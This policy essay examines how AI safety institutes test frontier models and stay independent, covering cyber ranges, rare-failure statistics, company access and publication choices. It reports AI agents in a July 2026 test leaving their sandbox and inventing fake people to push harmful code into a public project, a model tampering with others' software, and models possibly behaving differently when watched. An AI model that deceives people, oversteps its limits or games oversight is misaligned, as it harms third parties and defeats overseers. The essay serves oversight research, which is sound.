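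An institute cannot learn from testing a model whether the company's staff would notice a dangerous agent and stop it. For that, it needs access to the company's records and staff. Published policies are a poor substitute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the wording was often too vague for outsiders to judge whether a company had kept its commitments. Inside access can be much more productive. According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. AISI has also had some access of this kind, having attacked the monitors that frontier developers use internally.

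### The Zero Energy test

AISI's most striking recent result came from testing models with their safeguards off. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network that represents a small and weakly defended company. AISI once relied on hacking puzzles, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data. It began building simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and seldom included the monitoring a real defender would have (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

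The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that security experts recommend. AISI planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

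AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the computing infrastructure stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to hold much longer.

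Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so Astra's rate is probably higher. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

The test conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. It is hard to know how much the error mattered without a rerun, but the missing security team may have mattered more. Irregular, a private testing firm, put the model's average success at evading detection at 52% in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A company that watched its network closely might well catch the model.

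Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. AISI then saw the same model break into a hardened network eleven times. The two testers used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error could explain part of the difference in results. But an official who had read only Irregular's assessment would have been badly surprised in December, which is a good reason for a government to have its own testers.

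Zero Energy can no longer show how much better the next model is, because no model can do better than twelve out of twelve. AISI will need a harder range, and the last one took five months to build. The test also covers only misuse. AISI told the models to attack the network, so the results don't show whether they would attack one without being asked.

### Rare failures and the 30-day window

Testers may need far more than twelve runs to find out whether a model does something dangerous unasked. Suppose an agent does it an average of once in 10,000 runs, and one run doesn't affect another. The chance that 1,000 runs are all clean is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5%, so testers would have only about a 9.5% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 30,000 runs, that chance rises to about 95%.

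An institute usually faces the reverse problem. It has seen nothing wrong in N runs and wants to know how common the behaviour could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 1,000 clean runs, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in the example.

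The American order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model. The table shows what testers could learn in that time if every run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy did. One copy of the model, running continuously, would finish 46 runs.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Upper bound on the rate if all runs are clean | Copies needed to finish in 30 days | Cost of using the model |
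|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.5% | 6.5% | 1 | $7,700 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 22 | $168,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 218 | $1.7 million |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 653 | $5 million |

The test in the last row would use half of CAISSI's annual budget on one scenario for one model. Short tests are much cheaper, and an institute could easily put 30,000 questions to a chatbot. Cost is the obstacle to testing agents that work for hours, the kind involved in the summer's accidents. A rare failure also matters more once a model is widely used. A company that ran a million such tasks a day would see a 1-in-10,000 failure about 100 times a day.

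Testers are more likely to find a failure if they create conditions that tend to cause it. After the summer's accidents, AISI built simulations to see whether models would tamper with other people's software without permission, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is a much better use of 30 days than repeating an ordinary task thousands of times, but the resulting failure rate is hard to convert into a rate for normal use.

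The formula also assumes that runs are independent and that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, and neither is certain. In AISI's accident, one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. In another experiment in April 2026, AISI put an agent in a closed environment and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. If a model behaves better when it knows that AISI is watching, even 30,000 clean runs are weaker evidence than they seem of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of the company's argument that its models are safe.

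Developers can examine far more runs than institutes can. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which a model had got into somebody else's systems. At that rate, one in 47,000, an outside tester with 30,000 runs would have had slightly less than an even chance of seeing any. The search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened it to 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. An institute could not produce a sample that large, but it could provide an independent check on the search, in which Anthropic relied on its own model to find its models' misconduct.

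### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR, which isn't a government body, used non-public information to review Anthropic's risk assessments in October and November 2026. An institute could do the same work if a company gave it access.

The October review was quite limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims nobody intended, was low in July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

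Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would become more serious as models improved, because limited ability would no longer make up for poor monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

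METR had much better access for its November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

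METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

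This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explains that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

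METR also compared the public and private versions of what Anthropic had written about the automation of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

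Both versions may be honest, but an official who had read the public one might wait another year before asking about automated research, when the private one was a reason to ask at once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

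These reviews took few people. Two and a half staff working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks, so repeating the exercise at five companies would take roughly three people working for a year. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and could do that if the companies agreed.

### Before release

A test just before launch comes too late to catch what a model has already done inside the company. Anthropic's August report covers "Model 2", an unreleased model that the company used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Charnock and colleagues report that staff had also used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and said it made them about four times as productive on average.

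Testers who receive a finished model don't see what permissions it had when the developer used it internally. A developer might let an agent edit the code that trains the next model, or write some of its training data, for hours without anyone checking. If the agent tampered with that data, an institute could later find unusual behaviour in the new model and be unable to trace its source. Tampering like this is the main way internal use could lead to loss of control, and an institute can't rule it out with release tests, however many it runs.

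Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work a model does. For them it includes any model that helps with AI research, training, safety testing or the company's core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. This is sensible, because a model that is safe as a chatbot may be much more dangerous with access to the company's training systems. Laws in California and the EU already require some reporting on internal use but, as they point out, don't specify what it should contain. They propose four categories:

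| Category | What developers would disclose | What a government could judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of the company's computing power | How far the company is ahead of what the public can see |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training system an expert reviews | How far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed |
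| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls, attempts to defeat them, and results of tests for misalignment | Whether staff would catch a model that acted against instructions |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and what the company does about worrying behaviour | Whether anybody has clear authority to stop a model |

Companies could reasonably object that some of this would help their competitors. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal work might reveal a new project, or push a rival to speed up its own. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish summaries and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest new test scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner.

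The answers would still come from the company, so an institute would have to check some of them. METR has shown that several rivals will accept the same outsider: its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, and monitored everything its agents did, including their written reasoning. An institute that could observe such a test would learn about a model before internal use began. AISI is already paying more attention to these earlier stages. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that AISI published guidance in October on problems that appear while developers are training and testing models.

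### AISI's own accident

Better access also gives an institute more opportunities to cause harm. In July 2026, for example, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a good deal about what happened. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, but some went beyond the simulated network they were supposed to attack. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and invented several people to win the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

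The overall rate was ten runs in 122, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, about 3%. At those rates, a test of ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of catching at least one unauthorised action by Mythos 5, but only about a 25% chance for GPT-5.6 Sol.

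AISI's own mistakes contributed to the unauthorised activity. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. The instructions also didn't tell the agents not to deceive people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need this. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, through its general security monitoring. Earlier that month, AISI had published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used AI models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Such a search wouldn't have helped much here, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

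AISI stopped the related tests that day and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better-designed tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made all three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing.

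The pause lasted about nine weeks, long enough for two full 30-day windows to pass. AISI hadn't stopped testing new models altogether, as it still tested OpenAI's Astra in early September. But a country with only one capable institute has nobody else to run its most dangerous tests during a pause. Accidents elsewhere can interrupt access too. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had suspended external cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks after its models got into outside systems during tests by a private partner.

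### Trusting an institute with dangerous models

An institute should be able to contain a model that is trying to escape or do harm. AISI now accepts that containment shouldn't depend on the model behaving well. Its testers should have to justify each connection to the internet, and someone with the authority to stop the agent should watch it as it works. In July, AISI's monitoring didn't catch the agent on the first day, which left AISI more dependent on luck.

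An institute also has to check its own work before a test begins. AISI promised in August to make sure that its tasks were correctly specified, yet the Zero Energy setup error came in November, after it had resumed testing. That error seems only to have made the result harder to interpret. But the accidents at AISI and at Anthropic's testing partner also involved misconfigurations, so this is a common problem. A second team that hadn't built the test could try to break out of it before it begins.

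When something goes wrong, an institute needs complete records and a quick way to tell others. AISI detected its accident on 28 July and informed OpenAI on 3 August. It may have needed some of those six days to work out which models were involved, but an early warning with few details would have let both developers search their records sooner. OpenAI is now reviewing what it expects of outside testers, including how they isolate models, when they must stop a test and how they report incidents.

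These abilities take time to build, and a new institute doesn't need all of them at once. It could start by testing public products and move on to versions without safeguards once it has shown it can contain them, perhaps by inviting AISI to attack its test environment. Reading a company's documents and interviewing its staff carries no risk that an agent will escape, though the institute would have to keep the company's secrets. Access to the weights of a closed model could come last, on the developer's computers where possible.

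## Does privileged access cost an institute its independence?

An institute that has earned access to a closed model's weights risks losing that access if a report offends the developer. Its staff also work for a government that may want the same developer to build a data centre. Either relationship could influence what they write about the model.

### Two kinds of dependence

Economists call one form of this danger regulatory capture, in which a body set up to protect the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, described "cultural capture", which can happen without bribery when officials adopt an industry's way of thinking because they share a background with the people in it and admire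 them.

A company could gain from a gentler report, a missing topic or a delay until after launch, even though most safety institutes set no rules for it to weaken. Ministers might want the same things, but a government in a dispute with a developer may instead hope that its institute finds something wrong.

| What the institute depends on | How this could bend a finding | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
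| Developers, for models | Testers soften a criticism to keep access to the next model | Milder wording about companies that share more |
| Developers, for technical help | Testers accept the company's explanation of an odd result | Conclusions that nobody outside the company has checked |
| Developers, for recruits | Staff avoid offending a past or future employer | Lenient reports followed by job offers |
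| Developers, for permission to publish | The company strikes out the most damaging passage | A note that the company made redactions |
| Ministers, for money | Managers drop work that ministers dislike | Projects that end after a budget dispute |
| Ministers, for appointments | A director who fears dismissal avoids bad news | Abrupt, unexplained departures |
| Ministers, for leave to speak | Officials hold back a report or publish only part of it | Finished reports that never appear |

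A tester can soften a report without falsifying any numbers, for example by calling a correctly measured failure "limited" or leaving the worst example out of the summary. Outsiders would rarely notice, because they can't see the raw results or the first draft.

### Directors and reporting lines at the American centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then dropped him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal battle with the company over military uses of its models. A Commerce official was less specific in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying that the department had decided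 to move in a different direction.

Burns had a conflict of interest to manage, since he had joined Anthropic in December 2024 and would have overseen tests of its models. The usual remedy is recusal. US ethics rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it. Recusal would have been awkward at a centre that deals with so few companies. But a general worry about ties to developers doesn't explain the decision well. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July.

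Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although in April the department had simply called him the centre's next director. Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both men and asked the Commerce Secretary to explain why.

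The job then went to Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as head of the agency two weeks earlier. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press reported in ABC News that the centre still didn't have one. Because Raman runs both bodies, the centre has no leader of its own to argue with NIST over money or to object if NIST delays a report.

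The centre's reporting lines were changing too. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site, about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

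In November two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal and recent. It isn't clear whether they were describing the planned move or something looser. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee because Congress may have no written order to ask for and staff may not know whose instructions come first.

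### Interference or influence?

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The critics have some reason for concern, because the three officials would answer to Cairncross, who has already restricted what others can learn from testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names him among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. His office also made the September request to keep new models from AISI.

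Republican senator Ted Budd, who wanted the centre to publish again, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy, according to the letter his office released. He seems to have thought in June that the Commerce Department already no longer controlled the decision.

Others think that moving closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support them. Fall received a briefing on Anthropic's models, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. According to Transformer, their results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were being brought closer because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Testers whom nobody consults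 may be independent, but they can't correct a mistaken claim about a jailbreak before the government acts on it.

The same move could bring both interference and influence, because officials who can persuade the White House are also easier for it to pressure. For now, the critics have more evidence. The limits on publishing came first, and the extra money hasn't appeared. Transformer puts the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The executive branch runs that fund, so a third of the centre's money already depended on the administration's choices as well as on Congress. A larger budget and new reports on American models would be good evidence that the move brought influence.

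### Has anyone altered a finding?

No documented case shows a developer or a government altering a finding by AISI or the American centre. The Associated Press reported a fear that this could happen but gave no example. There is better evidence that political leaders have affected which results the public sees and how the government presents them.

In September 2025, for instance, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* placed above these results a statement from Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a warning about DeepSeek's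 security, but they are not evidence about French or Canadian models. A hurried reader could mistake Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI for the testers' own.

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation is more reassuring. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) says that staff committed to their benchmarks in advance, so nobody could drop a test after seeing an unwelcome score. They concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while by DeepSeek's own figures it matched models about two months old. They also reported that it cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An administration eager to show American dominance is unlikely to have wanted the cost result, so its publication suggests that staff could still report what they found.

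Committing to the tests in advance doesn't stop anyone from choosing convenient topics. The 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. The 2026 evaluation covered cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but not censorship. Under Trump's AI plan, the centre was supposed to study censorship in Chinese models and publish the results "as appropriate", as Khanna pointed out in August. Staff may have skipped the test, or run it and withheld the results. Either choice would affect what the evaluation covered without changing any published number. The 2026 evaluation came out on 1 May, before the reported order to stop publishing.

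The centre still publishes some work. NIST lists later assessments of Chinese models and guidance on handling incidents. But if the public sees tests of Chinese models and none of American ones, it will get a lopsided picture even if every figure is correct.

There is also little sign that developers have silenced AISI. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. AISI's staff are evidently willing to find fault with companies they depend on. Still, the companies decide what goes into those documents, and they probably prefer to mention flaws they have fixed.

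Even AISI's most alarming reports are weaker evidence of its independence than they look, because a report that a model is very good at hacking also advertises the model. Findings that a developer would rather hide are stronger evidence. For example, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring. If a manager cut a paragraph from a draft, perhaps half a dozen people would know, and most of them would risk their jobs by reporting it.

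### AISI inside its department

AISI is a directorate of the science department, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. The department's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for example, covered both technical cooperation and investment in data centres. Ministers negotiating over a data centre would find a damaging report from AISI inconvenient. Moving AISI to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade would leave it with much the same problem.

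The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar arrangement for decades. It had a duty to promote air travel as well as regulate it, until Congress removed the promotional duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. The conflict is less direct for AISI, which doesn't approve models and so can't be pressured into approving an unsafe one. Pressure would more likely lead it to delay a report or avoid a subject. Kyle ended AISI's work on bias in 2025, but he did so openly and didn't change its existing findings.

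AISI is also close to the prime minister's office. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was advising the prime minister on AI in July 2026, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Transformer presents these links as a reason for AISI's influence across government, but they also resemble the closeness that worries critics in Washington. An adviser who helped set a policy may be slow to publish a test showing that the policy has failed. So far, AISI has continued to publish results on American models, and its November letter to Burnham would have been unwelcome to a minister seeking investment.

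Parliament has looked at AISI several times but has not examined this question closely. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on the limits of voluntary cooperation, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights on gaps in regulation. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, does not appear to have published a review of whether ministers or developers have influenced AISI's findings. It could compare a sample of drafts with the published versions. In the US, the Commerce Department's inspector general could do the same for CAISI.

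### Staff from developers

The AI Security Institute advertises its "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, so an institute that refused to hire their former staff would struggle to understand what it was testing. Former employees also know which questions their old colleagues would rather avoid. Some left because they thought the company was careless, and may judge it more harshly than an outsider would.

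A researcher who leaves a developer for an institute may still own shares in their former employer worth many times a civil servant's salary, and a harsh report could lower the value of those shares. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of AISI's predecessor in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. US law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Neither institute appears to publish a list of who has recused themselves from which tests.

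Staff moving from the institutes to AI companies may be the bigger risk, since a tester who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable now. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving the government. Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October. Nothing suggests that either favoured the companies while in office, but staff below them can see that these companies hire people from government.

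Both countries restrict such moves without forbidding them. American officials may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter they handled personally. British civil servants may need permission to take a new job for up to two years after leaving, and their department can make them wait or bar them from lobbying. A long ban would protect AISI's reputation but make it harder to recruit people who have already turned down far higher pay. It would hinder recruitment less to take anyone negotiating a job with a developer off that developer's tests at once, and to publish yearly figures on where staff came from and where they went.

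### Lessons from accident investigators and budget forecasters

Other technical bodies have faced the same pressures for longer. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to find the causes of transport accidents, and housed it in the Department of Transportation alongside the FAA, whose decisions the board sometimes had to criticise. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the board recommended design changes. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 a cargo door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The following winter, Congress passed a law making the board fully independent of the department.

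The NTSB has five members, who serve five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. By law, the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, so legislators can see what the president's officials cut. The Transportation Secretary must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days. Despite these protections, President Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, long before his term was due to end.

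The board also depends on the companies it investigates. After a crash, the manufacturer's engineers help the board's investigators examine the wreckage, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. But the company takes no part in writing the board's analysis or deciding the probable cause. AISI could follow the same rule by letting a developer explain an odd result and correct factual errors, but not help write the conclusions.

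A body can gain some of this protection while staying inside its ministry. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch belongs to the Department for Transport, much as AISI belongs to the science ministry, but the law bars its investigators from taking instructions and requires them to publish their reports. Congress is considering a bigger change, moving the American centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June, calls for a study of the move. A separate, broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan would make the move but keep the centre in the Commerce Department. Some legislators have also discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety, but another department would have its own interests. The Energy Department, for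 example, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, is a useful model for AISI's relations with ministers. It has a legal right to the government information it needs. The Chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. It also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers. AISI could keep a similar log that also covers its contacts with developers, recording who asked for a change to a report and whether AISI agreed.

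Most of these features would not reduce AISI's access. A developer loses nothing if the director has a fixed term, if Parliament sees the budget request, or if ministers have to reply to findings in writing. Parliament would need to pass a law to make some of them secure, though the government could start the log immediately.

A duty to publish every report in full would be riskier. Accident investigators can publish in full because they have legal powers to obtain evidence, so an airline that dislikes publicity still has to hand over the flight recorder. But a developer that feared publicity could send AISI its next model late or not at all. Charging developers a fee to fund AISI could also backfire if they were free to stop paying, and a compulsory levy would need a statute.

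Cutting AISI off from ministers altogether could make it harder for the institute to get access to models. AISI reportedly regained access to unreleased American models in October because Narayan lobbied for it in private, and without a minister's support it might have waited longer. The government could let ministers keep lobbying for access while barring them by law from changing or delaying a technical finding.

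## What should institutes publish, and what should they withhold?

Even if the law stopped ministers from changing a finding, an institute would still have to decide whom to tell and how much. A developer needs to hear about a jailbreak at once, but publishing the same details could help a terrorist. If the institute tells only the developer, though, the public can't judge either of them.

### Reasons to publish

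Voters can't decide how much risk to accept from AI if only companies and officials know what it can do. When Burnham read AISI's loss-of-control warning to a committee of MPs, they could ask him what he planned to do about it. A secret briefing might have led to the same policies, but nobody outside the government could have asked whether they were enough. Voters don't need much technical detail to make these decisions. Somebody deciding whether to support licensing needs to know that a model can break into well-defended networks, and how reliably, but not which commands it used.

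Scientists need to know how an institute ran its tests. AISI and Irregular reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack hardened networks, and outsiders could look for the reason because both had described their tests. Other testers can't check a score for mistakes unless the institute also publishes the number of runs, the time limit, the tools and the state of the safeguards.

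People in danger may also need a warning. A hospital can disconnect an old server before an attack only if someone tells it the server is at risk. The warning has to name the product and the remedy, but it can usually leave out how the attack works.

Publicity also puts pressure on developers. An institute without legal powers can't fine a company that ignores a serious flaw, so publication is one of the few penalties it can threaten. It has to make that threat sparingly, because the company can respond by refusing to let the institute test its next model.

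### Reasons to withhold

An institute that tests for weapons knowledge ends up holding files that an attacker would want. AISI's experts could tell a newspaper that a chatbot had given them a recipe for anthrax and still withhold the recipe. Deciding what to publish is harder when the method is the scientific result. In 2011 two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The US government's biosecurity advisers first asked journals to leave out the methods, then supported publication of revised papers in 2012. One difficulty was that nobody had a working system for sending the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

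Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep a company's training methods confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold how often its safeguards fail. Publishing the failure rate may embarrass the company, but it gives competitors little they can use.

Institutes that depend on developers' consent also have to consider whether publishing something could put their access to the next model at risk. This concern is legitimate, but an institute could use it to justify hiding almost anything a developer dislikes. It should at least record each time it withholds something for this reason, and let a parliamentary committee see the record. An institute with a legal right to information has much less excuse for withholding on these grounds.

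Finally, a report can speed up a developer's rivals. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's November assessment. If other companies and governments learn that AI has doubled the speed of one company's research, they will see that the same investment might benefit them, even without technical details. But governments also need this information to prepare for faster progress.

### Four audiences

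The reasons to publish and the reasons to withhold conflict much less when an institute decides separately what to tell each audience. A model's developer can fix its flaws, so the developer should usually get all the evidence immediately. The main exception is the test questions, because a developer that knows them could train its model to pass.

Officials in the institute's own government need the information they can act on. Biologists with security clearances may need the full transcript of a dangerous conversation, while the health minister needs only a judgement of how serious it is. Giving the minister the transcript too would add risk without helping the minister decide what to do.

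Other governments need to know about dangers that could reach their people, but the risk of a leak rises with every recipient. If ten governments each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance that at least one leaks it would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. An institute can therefore send a warning widely but share the underlying method with very few governments.

An institute should publish its conclusion, the main uncertainties and the test conditions. Publication can often wait a few weeks, but an institute that sets no date may never publish.

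### What AISI publishes

AISI has become more willing to name models. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but readers could not tell which companies had made them. That November it began naming the models in joint reports with the US institute. By 2026 it was publishing named results quickly, including those for Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement and those for the Zero Energy cyber test in December.

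The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mostly combined results from more than 30 models. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. This is good evidence that developers can improve their safeguards. But because the report didn't name the two models, customers can't use the comparison to see which product is safer, and it doesn't embarrass a company that has fallen behind.

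Other findings reach the public only through the documents that developers release with their models. AISI seems more willing to name a model when reporting its capabilities than when reporting how its safeguards fail. It did name Kimi K3 when criticising its safeguards, but Kimi K3 is an open model, so AISI did not risk losing access to it.

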